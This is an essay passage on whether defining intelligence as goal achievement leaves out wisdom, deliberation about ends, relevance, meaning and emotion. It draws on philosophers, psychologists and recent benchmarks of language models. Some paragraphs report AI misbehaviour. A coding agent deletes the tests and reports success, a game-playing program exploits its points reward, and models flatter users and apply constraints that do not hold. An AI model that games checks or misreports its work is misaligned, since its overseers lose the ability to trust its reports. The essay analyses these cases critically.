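Horkheimer compares subjective reason to a razor blade sharpened so often that it becomes too thin for its work. He means that people who stop using reason to judge ends will eventually get worse even at technical tasks. The later history of computing gives little support to this prediction. His point that the Nazis put rational methods to monstrous use is much stronger, but it is a large-scale example of Aristotle's clever bad man, and Bostrom would accept it without changing his definition of intelligence. Even if people once believed that reason could supply ends, they may have been wrong, so that belief doesn't answer Hume.

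Joseph Weizenbaum brought the argument into computer science. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was alarmed that people took ELIZA, his simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, seriously. According to *Judging Computation*, he acknowledged the influence of Horkheimer's idea of instrumental reason. He was born in Germany, and what he knew about German academics under Hitler "weighed on me very heavily". His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of the book, explains that deciding is a computation that could in principle be programmed, while choosing takes judgement, which includes emotion and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, even if artificial intelligence proved possible.

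Weizenbaum called the habit of treating every question as one about means the "imperialism of instrumental reason". Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retell one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but felt that a moral objection was not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They had turned a question about whether to do something into a question about how to do it. A defender of the definition could reply that landmines were also a poor means of sparing civilians. And Weizenbaum's distinction does not prove that no machine could ever choose. He uses it mainly to argue about what people ought to hand over to machines, a question that better machines would not settle.

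### How to reason about an end

Neither Horkheimer nor Weizenbaum explains in detail how someone reasons about ends, and a follower of Hume will suspect that there is no such reasoning to explain. Aristotle himself wrote, earlier in the *Ethics*, that we do not deliberate about ends; a doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Several philosophers since the 1960s have tried to show that people deliberate about ends all the time.

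Suppose Maria is expecting a daughter and wants to be a good mother. This is a final goal, but it is far too vague to plan with.

Aurel Kolnai's paper "Deliberation is of Ends" (1962) argued, against Aristotle, that people do deliberate about ends. David Wiggins, in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" in the 1970s, thought that Aristotle's readers had misunderstood him. The Greek phrase that translators render as "means" covers whatever bears on an end, including its parts. For example, when Maria reads to her daughter at bedtime, this is part of being a good mother, rather than something that causes her to become one later. Before she can look for means, Maria has to work out what would count as being a good mother, for her and with this child. She considers keeping the girl safe, but sees that a mother who did nothing else would confine her. She considers making her successful, but remembers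 a friend whose parents did that and whom she has always pitied. For now, she settles on raising someone who can live independently and still likes to come home.

She could have achieved either of the ideas she rejected. She rejected them because neither was what she had wanted when she wanted to be a good mother, and she could not have learned that from a list of causes and effects alone. After that, she starts looking for means, such as a nursery that closes late enough.

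Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) deals with ends that conflict. Maria runs a restaurant and loves cooking for its own sake, but she also wants to be at home with her daughter every evening, when restaurants are busiest. Richardson holds that she can ask what she cares about in each end and revise both in the light of everything else she values. She doesn't need to put both on one scale and look for the best trade, perhaps three evenings at work and four at home, as she would if she treated this purely as a problem of means. She realises that she wanted to be at home every evening so that her daughter could count on her, and that regular breakfasts would do for that as well as dinners. She also realises that what she loves about cooking is feeding people she knows, which a big restaurant hardly lets her do. So she decides to open a small place that serves lunch.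 She still has to find the means, such as premises, but she reached this goal by working out what she valued in her original ends.

Richardson proposes coherence as the standard for revising ends. Maria's revised ends support and explain one another better than the old ones did, and on reflection she can accept the result. But the neighbour who lives for spite could revise his aims in the same way and become more consistently spiteful. Coherence offers a method for revising ends but does not guarantee that the revised ones are good. Aristotle would have said that the neighbour began with the wrong ends.

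Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about values that a person does not yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class hoping to come to love music that now bores her. The student might promise herself chocolate for going to a concert, but she knows that the chocolate is not what makes the music worth hearing. Callard says that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which rests on a partial grasp of a value and the expectation of grasping it better. Callard contrasts this with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value he thinks he already understands, such as money.

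Maria is in the student's position when she sits on the floor rolling a ball to a one-year-old and finds it dull. If her goal were already settled, her boredom might suggest that she should spend the time differently. Instead she suspects that she is missing something, and carries on in the hope of seeing it. She is not searching for means, because she does not yet have a clear end to measure them against. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) call choices like becoming a parent "transformative", because the outcome changes the person's preferences and sets present values against future ones. They count these choices among the problems that analytic techniques cannot solve. But a recruit to a cult may also carry on in the hope that its value will become clear, and may end up delighted, so Callard's account still needs a way to tell learning from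 being taken in.

### The higher-order goal

A defender of the goal-achievement definition can reply that Maria had one goal all along, to be a good mother, and that everything she did was an attempt to achieve it. On this view, if she revises even that aim, she must be serving some higher goal, such as living well or having aims she can endorse on reflection.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) finds it hard, if not impossible, to define rationality without a goal, since a machine that kept producing true statements to no purpose would not be very intelligent. He has a point, and Aristotle's wise person also aims at something. Bernard Williams, who defended a broadly Humean theory of reasons around 1980, was willing to count Wiggins's kind of reasoning as ordinary deliberation from desires a person already has. He observed that someone who wants an entertaining evening still has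 to decide what would be entertaining.

The reply works when we can describe the higher goal without mentioning the agent's conclusions about it. Suppose Maria really wants her daughter to be healthy at thirty and still on good terms with her. Strictness and indulgence are then rival theories about how to achieve this, and someone better at prediction would choose better between them. The reply also covers the kind of machine Russell proposes, which is unsure what people want and learns it by observing them. People's preferences exist whether or not the machine gets them right, so it can fail. But as Chang (2026) points out in *Architectural Wisdom*, such methods work out what the user wants and then pursue it, without asking whether it is wise to want it.

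The reply becomes empty when the higher goal is "whatever I conclude is worth doing", because Maria then achieves it whatever she concludes. Any behavior can be counted as achieving a goal in this way. If an agent behaves in some way π, we can say that its goal is to behave in exactly that way, and give it a reward of 1 for every step that follows π and 0 for any other. The agent then gets a perfect score, even if it is a drunk person or a stone lying still.

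Hutter says that behaviour once called irrational can often pass as rational with respect to the appropriate goal, so humans may already be near-optimal at achieving their goals. He doubts this but says he cannot rule it out, and nobody could if we can always choose the goal to fit the behaviour. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem because the reward comes from the environment.

A more careful defender of the definition will say that Maria's higher goal is to have the aims she would have if she reflected well. This goal has content because she could reflect badly, for instance in a rage or while ignoring half of what is at stake. But the defender then has to explain what reflecting well involves. Any plausible answer will include noticing what matters in a situation, giving it the right weight and not choosing premises out of resentment, which is a fair description of practical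 wisdom. The defender can build all this into the goal and say that achieving it takes practical wisdom, but this does not show that skill at finding means brings practical wisdom with it. Whether it does in people is partly a question for psychology.

### What psychologists measure as wisdom

*Modeling Wise Decision Making (2025)* divides the usual measures of wisdom into reasoning tasks and self-report questionnaires. In the best-known task, the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, participants think aloud about a difficult life problem, such as what to consider when a fifteen-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Trained raters then score their responses on five criteria: knowledge of human nature, knowledge of how to deal with life's problems, attention to context, allowance for differences in values, and handling of uncertainty. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes a measure in which interviewers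 ask people about their strengths and weaknesses as a friend. Questionnaires are quicker, but asking people how wise they are is awkward because wise people should be cautious about judging their own wisdom.

*How to measure wisdom* examines how several of these measures correlate with inductive reasoning and vocabulary, which intelligence tests commonly include, and with openness to experience and empathy. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

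| Measure of wisdom | Inductive reasoning | Vocabulary | Openness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Berlin Wisdom Paradigm | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.01 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other. Even the highest correlation for inductive reasoning, 0.22, gives a share of only about 5%, so how well someone spots patterns is a very weak predictor of their score on any of these measures of wisdom.

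These figures are uncertain because two subtests are not a full IQ test, and an unreliable measure correlates weakly with everything. Wisdom measures also differ in what they correlate with. People who describe themselves as wise also describe themselves as empathic, but the Berlin raters' scores are unrelated to empathy. Psychologists often check a wisdom test by seeing whether it correlates with the traits they expect wise people to have. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* concedes that this is partly circular, because those expectations come from the same theories and popular notions as the test.

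Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, studies what he calls wise reasoning, which involves recognising the limits of one's knowledge, seeking out other people's viewpoints and bringing them together, and allowing for uncertainty and change. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, which he co-wrote, reports that general cognitive ability does not necessarily lead to wise reasoning. It also finds that these features explain differences between people that measures of cognition and personality do not.

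Sternberg, who defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, published a separate theory of wisdom in 1998. He defined wisdom as using one's knowledge and skills for the common good, guided by positive ethical values and balancing one's own interests with those of others and of society, in the short and long term. Like Aristotle, Sternberg makes goodness part of the definition, but Grossmann's four features do not require it. A con man who knew the limits of his knowledge, saw things from his victims' point of view and adapted to every change would be very good at cheating people. Johnson and colleagues report that people who reason wisely are, on average, more inclined towards cooperation and the common good, though the con man may be an exception.

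The low correlations are good evidence that a high IQ does not make a person wise. They are much weaker evidence against Legg and Hutter's definition, because Legg and Hutter never equated intelligence with IQ and would count any wisdom that helps an agent achieve its goals.

### Wise machines

Johnson and colleagues, including Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation cannot solve. In one example, a woman called Willa hears her children arguing bitterly about money. She advises them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later, perhaps because she follows a rule of thumb that family comes first. But she also checks whether the rule fits the situation, and would question it if one child were taking advantage of the other. Psychologists call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The researchers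 argued that AI systems were especially bad at metacognition and often invented answers when they should have admitted ignorance. They were describing the models of 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may well do better.

One proposal is to give machines the right strategies, in addition to or perhaps instead of the "right" values. People disagree about values, and values have changed so much even in recent history that it would be rash to make today's permanent. One such strategy is a bias towards doing nothing when an action might be harmful by any of several conflicting norms. In the proposed test of a machine's wisdom, human raters mark its reasoning as well as its answers on new, detailed dilemmas.

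Johnson and colleagues list seven things that can make a problem intractable, but only two are about ends. Values may have no common scale, or the choice may change what the chooser wants. The other five, which include chaotic systems, patterns that keep shifting and computations too large to finish, make it harder to predict and plan. One of their examples of a wise person is Daphne, a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. Her goal is clear, but she lacks information. Legg and Hutter would call her intelligent. So a large part of what Johnson and colleagues want to build is better instrumental rationality, and they list it as an open question whether anyone could turn a wise AI to malicious ends. That would be impossible under Aristotle's definition of wisdom, since an AI that served such ends would only be clever.

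Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, draws the line in a different place. Intelligence accepts a goal and pursues it, while wisdom asks whether anyone should pursue it at all. He proposes an extra layer that sits above the part of a machine that does the optimising. Before the machine acts, the layer has to state how far ahead it is counting consequences, whose interests it is counting, and which losses nobody could undo. It then replaces the original objective U with a revised one:

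U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

H stands for the time horizon, R for the people affected, and I for irreversible losses. Other parts of the layer check the machine's proposed actions against rules, pass difficult cases to humans, and let humans change the rules.

Chang expects the objection that a truly intelligent system would consider long-term effects, other people and irreversible losses anyway, because they all affect its chances of achieving its goals. He calls this the "intelligence-completeness thesis" and admits that smarter systems do tend to handle such things better. But he answers that a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible does not gain the authority to question that goal by getting better at making paperclips. He adds that if intelligence implied wisdom, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be false. Both answers assume that intelligence means skill at pursuing a fixed goal,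 which an opponent who thinks judging goals is part of intelligence has no reason to accept.

His practical examples support his argument less than he thinks. In one, a coding agent told to clean up a codebase deletes the tests and reports success. In another, a patient takes pills for back pain while the injury causing it gets worse. But the patient presumably wants to be well, and whoever owned the code wanted it to keep working. Relative to those goals, the patient chose bad means and the agent misread its instructions, so greater intelligence might have prevented both mistakes, as the objection predicts.

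Gilgamesh, the hero of the Mesopotamian epic, seeks immortality after his friend dies, fails to get it, and goes home to his city, whose wall will outlast him. In Chang's reading, he replaces an impossible personal aim with a civic one. Hume could explain why Gilgamesh gave up on immortality after learning that he could not have it, but that discovery alone does not explain why he came to care about the wall.

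Chang also points out that language models became much more capable within three years but still flatter their users and make things up. This fits his view, because a system rewarded for pleasing people may get better at pleasing them. But he doesn't report how often models do these things, and both faults could have become rarer without disappearing. He acknowledges that his paper offers no experiments and no formulas for its six measures of wisdom, and that the boundary between wisdom and intelligence is blurred.

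Even if the layer works, it gives the machine another objective, U′, which the machine takes as given just as it took U. People write the rules the layer uses to question a goal. This fits Fourie's view in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025). He compares AI systems to a bed, whose purpose comes from the people who make and use it, whereas an oak grows and reproduces by its own nature. On this view, a machine has no ends of its own to reconsider. But many of Maria's ends also came from outside, from her parents and whoever taught her to cook. She made them her own by living with them and changing the ones she found fault with. Fourie's distinction is about where ends come from, so it does not show that a machine could never do the same. Chang's design would not let it, because he reserves changes to the rules for people as a safeguard.

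## Context and meaning

Any stated goal leaves out part of the situation it came from. When Maria asks a new helper at her restaurant to have the soup hot by noon, she expects him to know, without being told, to turn off the gas if the pan boils dry and to forget about the soup if a customer faints. Chang's extra layer of questions about time, people and irreversible losses was meant to restore some of this context, but somebody still has to notice which losses are at stake in a particular kitchen.

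### A boat race without a finish

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a computer game about racing boats. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. The researchers used the points as the program's reward and assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

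The program did very well by the goal-achievement definition, because it achieved its goal better than people do. On this view, the people who chose the goal made the mistake. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but anyone who looked only at the score could not have seen that something was wrong. The case doesn't show that a machine cannot grasp the point of a race, because the program received no information about what a race is for.

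### The frame problem

The researchers could have added a reward for finishing, and Maria could write her helper a longer list of instructions, but nobody can complete such a list because of the frame problem.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in its narrow, technical form in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. A program that reasons by logic has two rules, that painting changes an object's colour and that moving changes its position. It cannot conclude that the object in the garden is blue, because the rules leave open the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour. A programmer can add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need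 nearly 100,000 such statements.

Researchers instead wanted a default rule that an action leaves everything as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because the rule has endless exceptions (someone might move the object into a pot of paint) and a new fact never cancels an old conclusion in classical logic. So they developed logics in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. The encyclopedia entry describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

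Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how anyone works out what is relevant. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard, for example, has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon resting in it, but the teapot and the room temperature are unchanged. If the robot checked every belief after every movement, it would never finish making the tea. If it updated only the facts its task directly concerns, it would be quick but would miss that the spoon had moved. The designer can't simply supply rules about what is relevant, because relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that part of the shelf is now bare. So the robot has to recognise what kind of situation it is in, and it can do that only by picking out the relevant features, which is the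 ability it lacked to begin with.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was otherwise sympathetic to the idea that thinking is computation, but he saw this problem as a fundamental barrier to explaining everyday judgement as computation, because anything can turn out to be relevant to anything. The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied that people overlook consequences too, so a machine can get by with rough rules. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to draw even a rough boundary around what is relevant.

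Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue against Legg and Hutter that defining a goal already defines a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, with finding out what the problem is. Legg and Hutter usually reply that their score already reflects any useful ability, which includes noticing what is relevant. But AIXI, the agent with the top score, never has to decide what is relevant, because it has unlimited time to consider every possibility. The measure rewards good judgement of relevance in agents that need it, but doesn't explain what that judgement consists of.

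### Skilled coping

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, when students from its AI laboratory used to tell him they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. Marvin Minsky, the head of the laboratory, was convinced that a few million facts would give a machine common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls thinking that the real difficulty was knowing which facts were relevant.

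Minsky proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, together with the facts that normally matter in each. A machine using such a description might expect a cake and presents, but the description would not include the fact that Maria's brother is grieving this year. The machine would need another description to recognise that this party was different, and yet another to recognise when to use that one. Programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the difficulty by building "micro-worlds", artificial situations whose few possibly relevant features they had chosen beforehand.

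Dreyfus thought that people escape the regress because they do most things without reasoning from facts. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he describes skilled coping, in which a person responds directly to what a situation calls for. Someone leaving a room just goes out, without identifying an object as a door and inferring that it opens. When oil flares up in a pan, Maria puts the lid on before she has thought about it. In Dreyfus's account, she feels a tension between how things are and how they ought to be, and acts to reduce it without having to picture a goal. As she gains experience, a pan about to flare up gradually comes to look different to her from other pans.

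Dreyfus found support in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's studies of rabbits. When a rabbit learned to respond to a new smell, the patterns of brain activity for all the other smells shifted. Freeman concluded that a brain, unlike a computer, has no separate compartments for memories. Dreyfus took this as a model of how an animal could respond to what matters without searching through a store of facts.

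Skilled coping fits Bostrom's version of the definition poorly, because that version is about planning and means-ends reasoning. It fits Legg and Hutter's quite well, because they don't require an agent to picture its goal or plan. Sutton would say that Maria has a goal at the stove if treating her as having one is the most useful way to understand what she does. So Dreyfus disagrees mainly with a theory of how intelligence works. He was largely right about that, because the systems that now come closest to common sense learned from examples rather than relying on a library of hand-written facts.

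### Relevance and rules

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further than Dreyfus and argue that no algorithm can fully capture the judgement of relevance. They start from the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has defined all the possibilities in advance. Living things inhabit a large world, where problems are vague and clues are scarce or misleading. They argue that an algorithm always operates in a small world because a programmer has to specify, at least indirectly, what it can consider and what counts as a solution.

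Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to turn part of the large world into a small one. Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why an algorithm cannot do this in general. Nobody can list all the features of a situation that might matter, because there are endless ways to divide it up. The features that do matter share no property that a program could look for. And if a program treats choosing what to consider as a problem in itself, it first has to choose what to consider in solving that problem, and so on forever.

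In their view, organisms can tell what is relevant because they have something at stake. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so things are good or bad for it before anyone sets it a task. What matters also depends on the creature. A microscopic paramecium has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise glides through it. Machines have no needs of their own, so nothing is relevant to them.

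Jaeger and colleagues concede that an algorithm can imitate the judgement of relevance, though they think the imitation will always miss something. This matters because a machine that imitated good judgement well enough to get the same results would count as equally intelligent under the goal-achievement definition.

The regress is also less of a threat than it looks, because it applies to people as much as to programs. No agent can choose every frame by consulting another frame. Evolution and experience give an organism a starting point, and training gives a machine one. The machine's designers chose its training, but a starting point stops the regress wherever it comes from. The point about stakes is harder to answer. A machine might be very good at telling Maria what is relevant to her even if nothing is relevant to the machine itself. Much of Maria's sense of what matters comes from her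 feelings.

### Understanding words

Critics who say that the definition omits meaning may be thinking of what words and situations mean, or of what makes a life meaningful. John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, concerns the meaning of words. A man in a room receives Chinese characters, looks up their shapes in an English rulebook, and copies out the characters that the rules prescribe. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position. It handles symbols by their shape, or syntax, and he holds that syntax alone can never produce semantics, the grasp of what symbols are about that understanding requires.

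Dreyfus expected the programs of his time to fail, but Searle assumes that the program succeeds completely, so no improvement in performance could refute Searle's argument.

The functional reply is that understanding a word means being able to do certain things with it, such as answering questions, drawing conclusions and noticing when it doesn't apply. On this view, asking whether the man understands Chinese is like asking whether a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain does, because the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the one that answers in English could fail to understand Chinese even if the other understood it. Other critics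 suggested giving the program a camera and a robot body, so that it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle replied that the signals from the camera would just be more symbols.

Searle's Chinese room thought experiment cannot settle the dispute, because it relies on the man's report that he understands nothing, and Searle's opponents deny that the man is the right one to ask. If Searle is right, Legg and Hutter's measure still works as they intended, but it could give a top score to a system that understands nothing, and many English speakers would hesitate to call such a system intelligent.

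### How well language models handle context

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four chat assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) presents this as a clear modern example of the frame problem, because the question omits the car's location.

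Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model can give a correct answer for the wrong reason. When asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash to wash a car, a model may say "drive" because it takes into account that the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. Asking whether to walk there to buy a gift card would show the difference. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs of everyday questions. The two versions in each pair differ by a few words at most, such as "lamp" for "couch", but an unstated constraint applies to only one of them, which reverses the answer that human raters prefer.

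They measured what they call selectivity, which is how often a model follows the constraint when it applies minus how often it follows it when it doesn't. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 minus 1, or zero. The table shows the human raters and four of the ten models.

| | Follows the constraint when it applies | Follows it when it doesn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
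| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to beat the human raters, and it did so narrowly. The comparison somewhat favors people, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the same raters largely agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but in 18% of cases where no constraint applied, it followed one anyway. All ten models followed nonexistent constraints more often than they missed real ones.

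Li and colleagues also varied the distance in the car wash question for seven models whose probabilities they could read. Distance should make no difference, because the car has to be there anyway. But six of the models favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh favoured driving throughout, though mainly because it leaned only weakly towards walking even for a coffee 10 metres away. In a separate test of 14 models, the hardest questions were those in which something has to be at the destination. The models got 61.5% of these right on average, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds, such as questions in which a shop doesn't offer the service.

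Better instructions help less than early results suggested. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, making one model reason in a set order raised its score on the car wash question from 0% to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same method scored 100% in a ten-line prompt but between 0% and 30% in a sixty-line one. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models, and selectivity improved in only one of the twelve cases.

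Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Thirteen models, playing a city guide, had to choose a route to the library and say which of ten facts mattered. The facts included an apartment building on the verge of collapse and mimosa in bloom in a park. Several commercial models consistently scored well. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single scenario and the models only had to sort a short list, whereas in the frame problem an agent has to work out which facts to consider without being given a list.

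One older objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that AI has succeeded only in narrow domains, where the set of relevant facts is fixed in advance. That was a fair description when Dreyfus wrote in 2007, but it does not fit systems that answer everyday questions about furniture, prescriptions and car washes, and usually notice constraints that nobody mentioned. For the same reason, it is no longer plausible that an algorithm can deal only with what a programmer has foreseen, at least as a claim about behaviour. These results do not affect what Jaeger and colleagues say about stakes or what Searle says about understanding, because those are not claims about behaviour.

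The models still handle context unevenly, and answering a two-option question is much easier than handling a morning in Maria's kitchen. Li and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Meaning in a life

The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a life is meaningful when a person loves things worth loving and engages with them in a positive way. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that they also gave him a substance that made him love rolling stones. Wolf thinks this would make his life more pleasant but not meaningful, because stone-rolling isn't worth such devotion. Wolf also thinks worthwhile activity isn't enough by itself. A doctor who cures hundreds of patients without caring about her work does a great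 deal of good, but the work gives her own life little meaning.

Someone can be good at achieving goals without loving what they pursue or pursuing anything worth loving. A more intelligent Sisyphus, in this sense, would only roll his stone more efficiently. Wolf admits that she has no complete theory of what makes something worth loving, and someone who follows Hume may doubt that worth is anything beyond what people care about. Even so, most people would not want their children to live like a Sisyphus who has been drugged to love rolling his stone.

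Psychologists also treat purpose as only part of meaning. The Center for Process Studies' *The Metaphysics of Mattering* cites a 2016 paper by Frank Martela and Michael Steger that distinguishes purpose (having an overarching goal) from coherence (the feeling that one's world makes sense) and significance (the feeling that one's life matters). A person could lose coherence or significance while achieving all her goals.

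### Activities without an end point

In *Midlife* (2017), Kieran Setiya distinguishes telic activities, which aim at completion, from atelic ones, which don't. The terms come from the Greek word for an end. Cooking a dinner, writing a book and getting a degree are telic. Going for a walk, listening to music and spending time with friends are atelic, because people can stop doing them but can't complete them. Setiya worries that people who live mainly for projects don't have what they want until they finish one, and that finishing it ends something that gave their lives meaning, so they need another.

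Setiya doesn't advise anyone to give up projects. While Maria cooks her brother's dinner, which will be ready by eight, she can also keep him company, an activity that has no point of completion.

The definition can include keeping someone company, because a goal can be to keep doing something. "Achieving a goal" sounds telic, as if there must be an endpoint, but a thermostat never finishes keeping a room warm. Legg and Hutter's formula allows for such goals because an environment can give an agent a small reward for every round it spends with a friend, without any final state. (The rewards have to shrink over time, since their total cannot exceed 1.) Intelligence in their sense would also help people spend time with friends. Maria will see more of her friends if she remembers which evenings they are free and finds someone reliable to close the restaurant.

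The reply describes what Maria does better than it explains why she does it. In the formula, each evening adds to a total, so an agent would give up this one for two equally good ones later. For Setiya, Maria has all of an evening with friends while it is going on, so it is not an instalment of anything. A defender can fairly say that Maria needn't think about totals, and that a definition of intelligence needn't explain what is good about friendship. The difficulty comes when somebody has to write the goal down. "Keep spending time with friends" is too vague to score, so a designer, or Maria using a phone app, would have to count something, perhaps evenings per month.

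### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long holiday in Europe with two old friends. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target.

Nguyen, a philosopher, calls this value capture. A person begins with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. John and Shelley presumably wanted to be healthy, which for Nguyen includes feeling good in his body and no longer feeling clumsy after too much time at a laptop. Then something in the person's surroundings, often an institution, supplies a simplified version of the value, usually a number. A Fitbit counts steps because a mass-produced device can do that easily, and nobody knows how to make one that measures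 spiritual renewal. Finally, the number, exactly as supplied, comes to dominate the person's decisions. Nguyen guesses that John and Shelley never consciously ranked steps above art or friendship, but were guided by the step count because it was clearer than the value of either.

People can use a number without undergoing value capture. Someone who aims at a step count for a few months, but drops it if she doesn't feel better, is still judging it by her fuller idea of health. Value capture can also happen without changing what people say they value. Nguyen describes academics who would still say that they care about truth and understanding, but who judge each of their articles by how often others cite it. He calls this application capture, because people use the number in place of their values when they make judgments, but still describe those values in the same words.

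His main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied law school rankings in the United States. Before *U.S. News & World Report* ranked them, schools had different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving a poor local community, and applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most schools reshaped themselves to do well in the rankings. They may have done so only to protect themselves, since a school that slipped lost donations and applicants. The students are a better example because, although some had practical reasons to care about rank, as employers do, most seemed to care about it directly, according to Espeland and Sauder. They assumed that they should go to the "best" school and that the list showed which one that was.

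People often agree to all this, and buy a Fitbit because they want to be pushed. Nguyen thinks the harm remains, because it comes from the kind of value they take on. Institutions need values they can count and compare across thousands of people, and such values will rarely fit one person's life. He compares these values to off-the-rack clothes. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as possible, and he came home happy. He could make that change only because he treated his misery as evidence about the goal. Someone who takes his goal from a scale is more likely to conclude that he should train harder.

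Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. Clear goals motivate people, and others understand them at once. *The Value of Value Capture* agrees with him that a Fitbit poses a real risk of turning life into a game. It is harder to say how often this happens, because a holiday anecdote and a study of law schools cannot show how most people use their step counters.

The goal-achievement definition does not favor narrow goals, and a careful defender would say that John and Shelley achieved their goals badly, because they also wanted a good holiday with an old friend. This is a good answer as long as they still wanted that. The program in the boat race only ever aimed for points, but people can start with a richer aim and end up pursuing only the score. If the step count had entirely replaced what John and Shelley used to care about, their new goal would be the only one that counted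 under the definition, and they were achieving it.

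## Emotion and emotional intelligence

Nguyen learned from his misery that moving up the difficulty scale was the wrong goal for him. If feelings give people this kind of evidence, someone who lost most of his feelings should make bad choices even if he could still reason well. Neurologists have described a few people in roughly that condition.

### Knowing without feeling

The best known is a patient whom Damasio, in *Descartes' Error* (1994), calls Elliot. He had a wife, children and a good job when a benign tumour began to crush the front of his brain. Surgeons removed it along with the tissue it had damaged, which included much of the lower middle part of the frontal lobes (the ventromedial prefrontal cortex). Elliot could still move, talk and remember. But he needed prompting to get ready for work, and at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers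 by date, size or relevance. He lost that job and then others. Against his friends' advice, he went into business with a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. He also divorced twice.

Elliot did well on nearly every laboratory test. His IQ was in the superior range. He could sensibly estimate how many giraffes there are in New York, and he easily switched rules in a card-sorting test that many patients with frontal damage fail. He did just as well with social problems. When asked how someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot might keep the spouse from getting angry, he came up with as many solutions as healthy people did. When told that a person moves to a new neighbourhood and ends up with good friends there, he impeccably supplied the steps in between. Yet after listing plenty of workable options in one session, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

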